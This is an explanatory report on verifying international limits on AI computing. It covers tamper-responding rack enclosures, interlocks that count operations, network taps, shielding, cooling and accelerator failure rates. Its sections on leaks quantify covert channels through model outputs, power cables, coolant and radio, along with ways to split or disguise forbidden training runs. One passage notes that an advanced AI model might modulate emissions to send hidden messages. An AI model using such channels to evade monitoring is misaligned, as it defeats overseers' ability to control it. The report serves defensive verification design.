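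Harack and colleagues call the proposal highly speculative and suggest a way to make it less demanding. States could agree to use containers only for running finished models, and do all major training in large data centres at known locations. A state that left the treaty would put its training centres at risk of attack. Many of its containers would probably survive, so a rival would have less to gain from striking first.

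### How soon could each size be ready?

A new security feature has to be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished layout to the factory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore tells buyers to give chipmakers their requirements while the design can still be changed. Even after the new chips go on sale, older chips without the feature remain useful for years. These two delays make up the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for flexHEG features built into the hardware.

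If the manufacturer began serious work in January 2027, chips with the new features would displace older ones in frontier development between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. The time needed to change the designs is a rough guess, because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The estimate of how long older chips stay useful is based on data from the research institute Epoch AI on how fast each new generation has outgrown the last. If growth in computing power slowed, older chips would stay competitive for longer.

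An enclosure around an existing server or rack avoids both delays and needs less help from the chipmaker. Servers and racks come in standard sizes, whereas an enclosure for one accelerator has to fit closely around a particular board and its cooling plate. The NVL72 follows an open rack standard called MGX, so a third party could design an enclosure from published dimensions.

The same third party could add a guarantee processor without changing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card, because data sent between servers over the main network must pass through that card. A processor there can check the traffic without relying on details of the accelerator's internal design. Amazon already fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, which shows that a third-party card can work in the rack. Operators would still have to adapt their network management software,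 which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

A larger perimeter could be ready even sooner. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya aims to have one ready in weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make. This is only possible because the design relies on physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a highly capable state without such monitoring, if they ever can. The faster design would therefore always need people or equipment on the site.

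Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. As of December 2026, that deadline is no longer realistic for features built into chips, and sealed racks that respond to tampering are very unlikely to meet it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a rack, and TamperSec was looking for engineers to design and prototype its product, according to jonathan h's hiring notice. Even if a finished design existed on 1 January 2027, the false-alarm trial described earlier would occupy 300 racks for the whole year.

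Simpler protection could still be in place in 2027. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that seals and video surveillance would take one to five years, so the early end of that range has already passed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their network gateway in a few months. If governments agreed early in 2027, they could plausibly have guards, seals and the first taps at some large sites by the end of the year.

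Missing the target date matters less for enclosures than for chips. In 2029, an operator can still put an enclosure around a rack from 2027, but no one can add the new security circuits to an accelerator after it leaves the factory.

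## Can an enclosure help when nobody trusts the chips inside?

Putting an enclosure around existing racks does not remove any back doors already in the chips. An American verifier will not rely on anything Huawei accelerators report, and a Chinese operator may have similar doubts about NVIDIA's. One answer is to treat the accelerators as a black box. A separate device checks what goes in and what comes out, and the enclosure has to block every other path for data.

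FlexHEG puts the checking device inside a tamper-responding enclosure with the accelerators. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford propose putting it on the cables outside and surrounding the racks with shielding that technicians can open.

### The interlock

A monitoring chip beside the accelerator depends on readings that someone else could falsify. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose making the guarantee processor what they call an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. An interlock can read everything that passes and block what the rules forbid. It needs little information from the accelerator's designer, so engineers could adapt it to new chips fairly quickly.

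The interlock also controls who can read the accelerator's output. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each interlock creates a random key and sends it, encrypted, to its declared partners. The interlocks can therefore identify which machines are working together without relying on what the accelerators report.

Petrie and Aarne show how interlocks could count the operations behind a model trained on many accelerators. Each interlock keeps a table of every device whose data has reached it, with the number of operations that device had performed by then. It sends this table before sending any data. The receiving interlock adds the new entries to its own table and keeps the higher count where the two tables differ.

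Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the interlocks passed on only a running total, A's interlock would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 it received and get 5,000. With a table of each device's operations, it would have 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B and get the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million devices would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

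A cheater might try to split one large run into several permitted ones by bringing the partly trained model back in as new data. To prevent this, the interlock could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had seen the data's hash at least three months earlier. If the limit were 10^26 operations per run, a cheater would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 under this rule.

This scheme treats the accelerators almost as black boxes, but each interlock needs a count of the operations its accelerator has performed. It could read the accelerator's counters, which are easy to falsify, or estimate the number from power use. A stronger check is to repeat a random part of the calculation and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU so that it can do this.

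The closer the interlock is to the processor, the more it can check and the more data it has to handle. The network card, which Petrie and Aarne favour for existing machines, is the least demanding place for it. Both sides have to trust the interlock wherever it sits.

### Watching a cable from both sides

Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to building a processor that two rival states can both trust. A factory can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors. This adds no circuits and doesn't change the layout, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept for treaty inspections. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

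Alternatively, each side can bring its own devices and check the other's. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. It depends on passive optical splitters, which give each side a copy of whatever the other side's device sends. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused so that some of the light in one passes into the other. A splitter has no electronics to corrupt, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope.

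A network tap records what a cable carries, using either such a splitter or a device that receives and resends the data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, finds taps most practical on the links between a data centre and the outside world, which carry relatively little data. Links between racks carry so much that a verifier would probably have to record random samples instead of everything. The copper cables inside a rack are even harder to tap, because no passive device can split their signal. Tapping them would require help from the makers of the switches or signal-boosting chips, and manufacturing could not start for at least a year. This is another reason to enclose the whole rack, since the cables leaving it are fibre.

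Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway for the outside links. It handles an outgoing packet of data in three steps:

1. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as padding and arbitrary reference numbers. Some of the replacements have to be random. Each side's device commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
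2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which stops the prover from signalling through their timing.
3. A processor belonging to the verifier computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The prover gets a copy of this signal through a splitter, computes the hash independently and confirms that nothing else went out.

When the verifier later asks for the data behind a random selection of hashes, the prover supplies it to an isolated set of computers on the prover's site. In Cankaya's plan, these computers form at least three small clusters, including one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster repeats the calculation and checks whether the treaty allowed it. All the clusters must agree before a short verdict leaves the room. If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check.

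Repeating a large model's computation in a practical time requires accelerators, which nobody in this scheme trusts. Cankaya proposes withholding the prover's claimed result from them. A small, simple device gives an untrusted accelerator the inputs, then compares its output with the claimed result. A compromised accelerator cannot copy a result it never received, so it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

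### Leaks through the monitored cable

A cheater could hide messages in an AI model's answers. Small rounding differences between machines can change which word a model picks, so auditors who repeat the work have to tolerate a few mismatches. The cheater can use this tolerance to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For a site with 200,000 accelerators that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

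200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a cheater who controlled all the answers could send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. A single pod of 576 accelerators could leak about 115 kilobits per second.

The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. The prover would record details such as the software version and how many requests the machine processed together, so that auditors could reproduce every rounding error. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that DeepSeek published in April 2026, which reportedly gives repeatable results on a leading model with little loss of speed. If other large operators can do the same, this leak should shrink towards zero.

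Faked hardware failures are a much smaller problem. A cheater could encode a few bits in the point where an answer breaks off, but a site of this size would normally have only about 96 failures a day. That many could carry roughly 1 kilobit a day.

A simpler check limits how much data crosses the cable, without reading any of it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried this on two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 accelerators. The servers exchanged 2–3 gigabytes per second when training a model together, but averaged about 10 kilobytes per second when answering questions with a finished model. Image generation was the most demanding permitted use tested, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second therefore separated training from permitted work, except when a server first loaded its model.

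They also tested a training method called DiLoCo, in which each server works alone for 500 steps before the two exchange updates. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The limit still made cheating very slow, because sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second would take about 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run would have moved all its data in about an hour at the measured speeds. However, the monitor was software on the operator's own servers, which a treaty verifier could not rely on, and a verifier could not tell from a limit what a pod is being used for.

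### A metal room around eight racks

Taps and limits are useless if data can bypass them. Cankaya and colleagues assume that their gateway is the only way for data to leave the site, and they leave the shielding to others. MIRI tried to provide that shielding in its May 2026 design.

The design assumes the servers may contain hidden transmitters that even a trained inspector would miss. These might use radio, sound, vibration, electrical signals in the power cables or cooling system, or extra signals in the optical fibres. MIRI argues that the list of possible channels is short enough to cover completely, though it admits this is a strong claim and invites others to find gaps.

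A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the eight racks on at least five sides. One millimetre of steel absorbs practically all radio waves at the frequencies of a computer's memory, so the openings matter much more than the walls. Every passage for air, water or cables has at least two right-angle bends. More metal sheets separate the racks, and filters on the power cables remove most electrical signals. On the optical links, the verifier's equipment can convert the incoming light to an electrical signal and resend the data with a new laser, which blocks anything hidden in the properties of the original light.

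Jammers inside the enclosure fill the radio bands with random noise, and the walls keep that noise from disturbing equipment outside. The verifier uses antennas to detect signals that should not be there, and can do this despite the jamming in two ways. The jammer can pause without warning, too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react. Alternatively, the antenna's electronics can subtract the noise, because the verifier knows exactly what the jammer is sending. Engineers have done this with ordinary radios and reduced the noise by a factor of about 8,000.

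Inspectors arrive unannounced and check a random sample of the hardware for hidden devices. They may open a server, X-ray its parts or take some away to dismantle. MIRI also sees some value in keeping details about the sensors secret, because a cheater who does not know how sensitive they are has to assume that even a faint signal might be noticed.

The enclosure has no tamper-detecting mesh and no mechanism to erase keys or disable the accelerators. MIRI estimates that its parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the racks.

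### Why a few kilobits per second may be acceptable

MIRI does not try to block every hidden signal. It would tolerate a few kilobits per second, because this makes the defences much cheaper and easier to build. The reasoning starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. The limit is mathematical, so even the most advanced state cannot build a transmitter that exceeds it.

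Suppose a hidden transmitter uses a band 1 GHz wide. If its signal is as strong as the noise, it can send up to a billion bits per second. To limit it to 1 kilobit per second, the verifier has to make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. The effects of the defences multiply, so none has to achieve this alone. For example, the walls and bends might weaken the signal by a factor of 10,000. If the jammer's noise is 150 times as powerful as the strongest transmission that the sensors and inspectors could miss, the noise is 1.5 million times stronger than the weakened signal.

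At 5 kilobits per second, sending out the 70 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about three and a half years:

70 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 5,000 bits per second ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds

The same rate has very different consequences for other kinds of data:

| What a cheater might send | Size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A text of 100,000 words | 0.6 MB | 16 minutes |
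| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 GB | 3.5 years |
| All the updates in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo run | 100 GB | 5 years |
| Weights of DeepSeek V3, at one byte per parameter | 671 GB | 34 years |

The cap is therefore very effective against smuggling out a large model or secretly training one across several pods. It is much less effective against a pod that runs a forbidden model by itself and sends out only the answers. At 5 kilobits per second, the pod could send about 100 words every second, which is plenty for computer code or a weapon design. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this danger and say the verifier needs other checks on how the accelerators spend their time. For example, the verifier could work out how much computing the declared jobs would have required and ask the prover to account for the rest.

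The cap also applies to each pod separately. A site with 100,000 accelerators has about 174 pods of 576. If each pod leaked a different part of the same 70 GB model at 5 kilobits per second, the whole model would leak in about a week. The cheater would have to hide a transmitter in every pod and also get the signals out of the building, and discovering any one transmitter would expose the scheme.

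Cankaya suggests periodically wiping the memory of each pod. The verifier fills all of the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces, with a deadline too short for the pod to fetch them from another machine. If the pod returns the right data in time, its memory has no room for anything else. The process takes tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its storage drives.

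Wiping memory would make the cap on hidden signals much more useful. If the verifier wiped a pod every month, a cheater attempting the 200-day training run described earlier would lose the unfinished model each time, and the hidden channel would be too slow to save a copy elsewhere. But research on memory wipes is at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

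### Guards, inspectors and a three-week study

MIRI's design is meant only to counter covert adversaries, and it assumes a guarded site. Cankaya's version requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Without this monitoring, someone could unplug a tap or carry out a storage drive.

The evidence for the design is limited. MIRI's conclusion rests on a three-week study of published research, and no one has built a prototype. MIRI expects treaty members to want to build one and try to defeat it before they rely on it. The design is probably weakest against hardware that a supplier hid during manufacturing. MIRI is not sure whether inspectors or cheaters have the advantage there, and has only an intuition that dismantling some of the hardware would deter many attempts.

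The gateway is not much further along in development. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre is more than 2,500 times faster. Other researchers have built active wardens that handle such links, but they designed them for a single owner who trusts the device. If a demonstration takes only the few months that Cankaya and colleagues expect, resolving these doubts should take fairly little effort.

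A state could also build a copy of the whole system and practise attacking it in secret. Cankaya accepts this but points out that an attack on the real site would have to get past every layer at the same time, on every attempt.

When the system detects a mismatch, the verifier may not know what caused it. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and auditing software can have faults. A prover that can always blame an error won't be deterred by the threat of discovery, but the treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats every error as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would settle whether the prover cheated.

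### Is it enough to notice cheating?

Supporters of this approach rely on deterrence. A covert adversary has no reason to cheat if:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

The verifier can add more layers to raise the chance of catching tampering, so no single layer has to be unbreakable. If guards and cameras would notice anyone who tampered with a rack, an enclosure that also destroyed the accelerators would add little deterrence and create a serious risk of false alarms.

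Petrie and Aarne accept this for claims about past use, but not for promises about future use. A government that leaves the treaty can unplug the taps, open the doors of the metal room and keep using its accelerators.

Two sides can check each other's devices through optical splitters only while both have devices in the building. After the verifier's staff leave, any device that still enforces the rules has to work unattended, surrounded by engineers who want to defeat it. The verifier must be confident that it will withstand them, and the owner must be confident that it contains no hidden way to sabotage the accelerators. Enforcing a promise about the future therefore requires a processor that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers out of reach.

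Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful because the guarantee processor can be far simpler than an accelerator. They would publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, similar to Cankaya's idea of comparing devices that only one side trusts. However, Cankaya's clusters release nothing unless they all agree. That rule is safe for a report, where a disagreement only leads to an investigation, but would be a poor one for a device that controls whether accelerators run, because one faulty or malicious processor could stop them all.

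Cankaya and colleagues have the stronger case on what anyone can prove today. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. The guarantee processor also would not be especially simple. At 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's 208 billion transistors, it would have about a billion, although Petrie and Aarne think a less powerful processor might be enough.

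A treaty loses more by doing without tamper response when the forbidden work would take longer. A state that took back a site with 100,000 accelerators could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in little more than a day, if the work could be spread over all of them without loss. Even with an immediate alarm, the other members would have almost no time to respond. A run of 10^27 operations would take the same site more than nine months, assuming each accelerator sustained 40% of 10^15 operations per second. An alarm on the first day would then give other governments a good deal of time to act.

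## Can a sealed rack be cooled, powered and connected?

An enclosure around a rack has to let heat out and let power and data in, whether it destroys the accelerators when it detects drilling or only blocks hidden signals. Heat is the largest problem. At 1,200 watts each, the 72 B200s in an NVL72 rack produce about 86 kW. The other processors, the switches and the power supplies bring the total to about 120 kW, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. That is roughly the output of 50 domestic ovens.

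Newer racks run hotter. NVIDIA uses 227 kW as the design power of the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is now in full production. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker GIGABYTE, gives a limit of 240 kW, while NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* gives 330 kW for the same rack. These are planning figures, so an enclosure designer would be wise to use the highest. Kyber, the next rack design, has reportedly slipped to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

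Water can carry this much heat in a fairly small pipe. The flow it takes is:

flow = heat ÷ (specific heat of water × temperature rise)

If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 120 kW takes:

120,000 W ÷ (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 2.9 kg per second

This is 2.9 litres a second. NVIDIA's guideline of at least 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt gives almost the same answer, 3 litres a second. The 10 °C rise is realistic because coolant enters a Rubin server at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

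| Rack | Heat | Water flow for a 10 °C rise | Pipe width if the water moves at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 120 kW | 2.9 litres/s | 4.3 cm |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower figure | 227 kW | 5.4 litres/s | 5.9 cm |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher figure | 330 kW | 7.9 litres/s | 7.1 cm |

The rack needs one pipe of this size in and another out. The real coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, so it carries slightly less heat than pure water. Fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres of air a second to remove 120 kW if the air warmed by 10 °C.

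### A barrier under the cold plate

The boundary could run between each chip and its cold plate, the metal block that coolant flows through. All the plumbing would then be outside the boundary, and a technician could replace a pump or hose without breaking a seal. But the chip's entire heat output would have to pass through the barrier, which makes the chip hotter by:

temperature difference = heat × thickness ÷ (thermal conductivity × area)

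If 1,200 W flowed evenly through 16 cm², roughly the area of a B200's silicon, a copper sheet 0.25 mm thick in its path would raise the chip's temperature by only half a degree. A plastic sheet of the same thickness, about as thick as Immler and colleagues' tamper-detecting cover, would raise it by more than 900 °C. Even 0.01 mm of plastic would raise it by almost 40 °C.

A mesh needs insulation between its tracks, so it can't be solid copper. Some ceramics, such as aluminium nitride, insulate electrically and still conduct heat well. A 0.25 mm layer of aluminium nitride would add about 1 °C. The extra joint may matter more, since a 0.05 mm layer of good thermal paste would add 7 or 8 °C.

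The operator could compensate with colder coolant. NVIDIA cites industry estimates that raising the chilled water temperature by 1 °C saves about 4% of cooling energy, so running 7 or 8 °C colder might raise that energy by around 30%. The operator would also have to run chillers on days when outdoor radiators would otherwise be enough.

This barrier takes up almost no space and leaves an attacker very little surface to work on, but the rack needs 72 of them, each fitted to its board, and NVLink still has to cross the boundary. It makes more sense as an inner layer than as a replacement for a rack enclosure.

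### Air through the wall

A Blackwell NVL72 still needs some airflow. Liquid-fed cold plates cool its GPUs and CPUs, but fans cool the network cards, drives and power supplies. The engineering blogger manishklach says liquid removes over 90% of the heat in the closely related GB300 version. If air removes 10%, or 12 kW, the fans have to move about a cubic metre of air a second. At an air speed of 2 metres a second, the intake needs half a square metre of clear opening, which is more than a third of the rack's front, and the exhaust needs the same area.

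Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with metallised foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. Radio sensing would monitor the foam's exact shape, so cutting it would change the readings. Nobody seems to have published a test of this idea. Foam also resists airflow, so the openings would have to be larger or the fans stronger. Fans already caused many false alarms in Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' radio experiment. An attacker would also have about a square metre of porous material to probe for a path.

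Another option is to keep the air inside and blow it through a radiator connected to the liquid cooling. This removes the need for vents but takes up space in or beside the cabinet. Without the radiator, the walls would get far too hot. If each square metre of wall loses about 10 W for every degree above room temperature, a sealed cabinet with nine square metres of wall would need walls about 130 °C hotter than the room to lose 12 kW.

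Vera Rubin largely removes this problem. Liquid cools every component, the trays have no fans, and solid front panels replace the perforated ones. If 1% of the rack's 227 kW still escaped into the air in the cabinet, the walls could shed it at about 25 °C above room temperature. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, designers had to plan for both air and liquid cooling, but a sealed cabinet for the racks now shipping needs no large vents.

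### Liquid through the wall

The simplest liquid-cooling design runs the existing pipes through the boundary. This doesn't raise temperatures and takes up very little space, but it gives an attacker two openings several centimetres wide that lead through the rack's manifolds to the cold plates, where only a little metal separates the coolant from the chip's package. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with a protective layer that lets liquid through, as the foam does for air. The layer would have to pass several litres a second without clogging, and the pumps would have to work harder to push coolant through it.

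Pipes can also carry signals. MIRI cites an experiment that sent 4 megabits a second as ultrasound through steel and water, and estimates that a voltage applied to the coolant could carry hundreds of kilobits a second. It proposes electrically connecting the pipes and water to the enclosure wall, and letting the water fall through air in a transparent tank to interrupt the sound. An inspector could also see any cable hidden in the stream. For eight Vera Rubin racks at the higher figure, though, about 63 litres a second would have to fall through the tank, and pumps inside the enclosure would have to restore the pressure.

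In Petrie and Aarne's other liquid design, the coolant stays inside the enclosure, circulating in a closed loop. At the enclosure wall, it transfers its heat through thin metal plates to the building's water. Data centres already use coolant distribution units to transfer heat this way. NVIDIA's reference design puts these units in galleries beside the data hall, where each group of units serves many racks.

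Moving this heat exchange to the rack's wall need not require colder outside water, because it replaces an existing step. If the operator also keeps the old units, the heat has to pass through two exchangers. With a 5 °C difference across the second one, the outside water would have to arrive at 40 °C to supply the rack at 45 °C.

The cost in space is higher, since every rack needs its own exchanger and pumps. Eight racks in one enclosure could share them.

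The closed loop is the hardest of these designs to get a tool through. To reach the coolant, an attacker would have to pierce the plates, and a hole would let one loop leak into the other. A pressure sensor in the inner loop could detect this unless the attacker had matched the two pressures. NVIDIA's racks already have leak detectors to prevent damage. The closed loop looks like the best design for a rack that should stay closed between inspections, although it puts pumps, which wear out, where they are hard to reach.

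### Power cables

The designer should keep the power shelves inside the boundary, because the cables that cross the wall can then be much thinner. In a Blackwell NVL72, cables bring alternating current to eight power shelves, which convert it to direct current at about 50 volts. Delivering 120 kW at that voltage takes 2,400 amps, and the Vera Rubin rack has a liquid-cooled copper bar rated for 5,000 amps, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*. A three-phase supply at 415 volts delivers the same 120 kW with about 170 amps in each phase.

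A power cable can also carry data out, just as household adapters send internet traffic through mains wiring. The usual defence is a filter that passes the 50 or 60 Hz supply and blocks faster signals. MIRI notes that even the commercial filters sold for secure government sites typically let through frequencies up to several kilohertz. Using the Shannon–Hartley formula, it calculates that each cable could carry 10 kilobits a second if 10 kHz gets through and the hidden signal is as strong as the noise. The 64 such cables in an eight-rack pod could together carry 640 kilobits a second, or 4.3 megabits a second if the signal were 100 times stronger than the noise.

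That is far above the few kilobits that MIRI wants to allow, so filters are not enough. MIRI would also jam each cable, as it would the radio bands, and expects the jamming to cut the leak to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 bits a second each, the 64 cables would leak 3.2 kilobits a second, using up much of the allowance before counting any other opening.

Software can also send a signal by varying how much power the processors draw. MIRI cites an experiment that reached 1 kilobit a second this way with no added hardware. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks contain capacitors to smooth sudden changes in load. These should also weaken the signal. Kyber racks will take 800-volt direct current, so their filters would not have to pass 60 Hz and could block slower signals than today's filters can.

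An ordinary blackout could set off false alarms in every rack at once, unless the sensors have their own battery and thresholds that allow for blackouts. NVIDIA's reference design gives the GPU racks no uninterruptible power supply, so they lose power whenever the grid fails. The cooling plant that serves them has none either, and relies on the cold water already in the pipes until generators start.

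### Optical links

Each Blackwell NVL72 server has four 400-gigabit ports for the network that links accelerators in different racks, and four more for storage and management. The rack holds 18 servers, so up to 144 fast cables could leave it. Each server also has three slow copper management connections, but these run to switches in the same rack, so only the switches' outgoing links need to pass through the enclosure.

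Fibre is the easiest of these openings to shield. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so a fibre can pass through the wall in a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves. An empty round tube blocks frequencies below a cutoff:

cutoff in GHz ≈ 17.6 ÷ diameter in cm

A tender for a shielded cabinet on the procurement site BidNet Direct requires openings of this kind for 20 fibre cables, each 0.23 inches (0.58 cm) thick. A tube of that width has a cutoff of about 30 GHz. Well below the cutoff, a radio wave loses about 99.9% of its power for each tube diameter it travels, so a tube 2 cm long weakens a 10 GHz signal by about 100 decibels. A honeycomb air vent works the same way, using many small tubes side by side. Coolant pipes are too wide for this, so the designer would have to split the flow into narrow channels or rely on bends.

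The tube does not stop signals hidden in the fibre's own light. MIRI would block those by resending the data with a new laser. Where that costs too much, it suggests connecting one sensitive detector to many links in random order, so that a cheater never knows which link the detector is checking.

Each cable entering a tamper-responding enclosure also needs a gap in the mesh. A sensible design would build sockets permanently into the wall and continue the mesh around and behind them. A technician could then replace a damaged external cable without disturbing the sensors.

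### What shielding can and cannot detect

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires racks to have 100 decibels of shielding from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, figures taken from the American National Security Agency specification NSA 94-106. The SL5 standard gives two reasons for shielding: a foreign state can extract secrets from the radio waves that electronics give off, and an advanced AI model might learn to vary those waves to send messages.

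The requirement is a preliminary draft, and its appendix does not settle whether racks need the full specification or a reduced one. The low end of the frequency range is particularly hard to meet because slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal easily. Another tender on BidNet Direct, for a whole shielded room, requires 100 decibels of attenuation against most signals but only 55 against magnetic fields at 10 kHz. A reduced specification would lose little protection at low frequencies, since slow signals carry little data. MIRI cites an experiment in which a magnetic signal carried data out of a metal cage at only 40 bits a second.

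A shielded rack is a well-sealed metal box that stops signals from leaking, but it has no sensor to detect someone drilling into it. A later leakage test might also miss the hole. A 0.3 mm hole through 1 mm of steel is a narrow tube more than three diameters long, so signals up to 10 GHz would still lose roughly 100 decibels passing through it. The test would be more likely to find the hole if the attacker left a wire in it, because a wire can carry signals that the empty hole blocks. An attacker could also push a thin needle straight through a cell of a honeycomb vent without drilling, and the shielding would not detect that either.

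The SL5 standard therefore sets a separate requirement for tamper protection, which applies to the accelerators and lets the organisation choose the mechanism. A verifier who needs both shielding and tamper protection would have to add a mesh or radio sensors to the shielded rack. The two work together fairly well, because the metal walls also keep outside radio noise away from the sensors.

### Shielded racks on the market

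Shielded racks are sold commercially, but the published models are for ordinary electronics. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) describes a cabinet that provides up to 100 decibels of shielding at 10 GHz and has an optional fan tray. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) describes a newer model that has built-in power filters and panels for fibre but provides only up to 80 decibels. At 80 decibels, a rack lets through 100 times as much signal power as it would at the SL5 level.

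The cabinet in the first tender would supply far less power than an AI rack needs. Its two power filters must accept 10-gauge wire, which typically carries about 30 amps. At 240 volts, two such circuits supply about 14 kW, or an eighth of what a Blackwell NVL72 draws.

NAVFAC's *Class 5*, a page from the US Navy's facilities command, describes a government-approved cabinet for running classified computers. The cabinet should withstand 20 hours of attempts to get in without leaving a trace. Each of its fans has to move at least 105 cubic feet of air a minute, which removes about 600 W if the air warms by 10 °C. Each B200 would therefore need two fans.

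As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of 100-decibel shielding on a rack that draws 120 kW or more, though a government or a specialist supplier may have built such a rack privately. MIRI expected such shielding to be difficult partly because of airflow, but Vera Rubin's liquid cooling removes most of that problem. Suppliers already sell filters for the currents involved. A team could test the rest without an AI rack by filling a shielded cabinet with electric heaters that draw 227 kW, fitting the pipes, power filters and 144 fibre openings, and measuring how much of a radio transmitter's signal gets out.

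## What do repairs and the enclosure itself cost?

Even with good cooling, parts inside a sealed rack will still break. In an ordinary NVL72, a technician can replace a server with a dead accelerator while the rest of the rack keeps working. In a sealed rack, someone first has to switch off the sensors or erase the keys. Every authorised repair also gives the prover's engineers a chance to fit an altered board, hide a transmitter or measure the sensors for a later attack while the door is open.

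Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed. They think this would be feasible if failures that need repair were extremely rare, but records from large training clusters suggest that such failures are more common than that.

### How often do accelerators fail?

The best-known record comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 accelerators. Lockwood, whose online reference notes reproduce the breakdown, lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. Together these give a yearly rate of:

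220 failures ÷ 16,384 accelerators × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09 per accelerator

(The table gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the rate is about 8%.)

At 9% a year, a rack of 72 accelerators would have about 6.5 failures a year. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance of a year without one is:

e^(−6.5) ≈ 0.0015

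That is about 0.15%, so almost every rack would need a repair in its first year. With 11 spare accelerators inside, the rack would have about a 97% chance of running at full capacity through the year.

Meta has since published newer figures. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Of the 678 interruptions they classify, 155 came from GPU memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation. If each server holds eight GPUs, the yearly rate is:

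0.0023 × 365 × (205 ÷ 678) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.032 per accelerator

This is about a third of the Llama 3 rate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to earlier work on specific faults and to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. They count some other GPU faults among 122 failures of "PCIe devices", a category that also includes storage drives. Counting all 122 as GPU faults would raise the rate to about 5%.

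However, the same paper gives a much worse figure for a larger cluster of 100,000 GPUs, where Meta's production data show a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If GPUs and their memory cause the same share of these failures, their failure rate is 8.8% a year, almost the same as for Llama 3. The share may well be lower, since a cluster spread over several buildings has more network equipment that can fail.

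| Data | Failures per accelerator per year | Failures per 72-accelerator rack per year | Chance of a year without one | Spares needed for about 97% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 9% | 6.5 | 0.15% | 11 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 3.2% | 2.3 | 10% | 5 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, same mix of causes | 8.8% | 6.4 | 0.2% | 11 |

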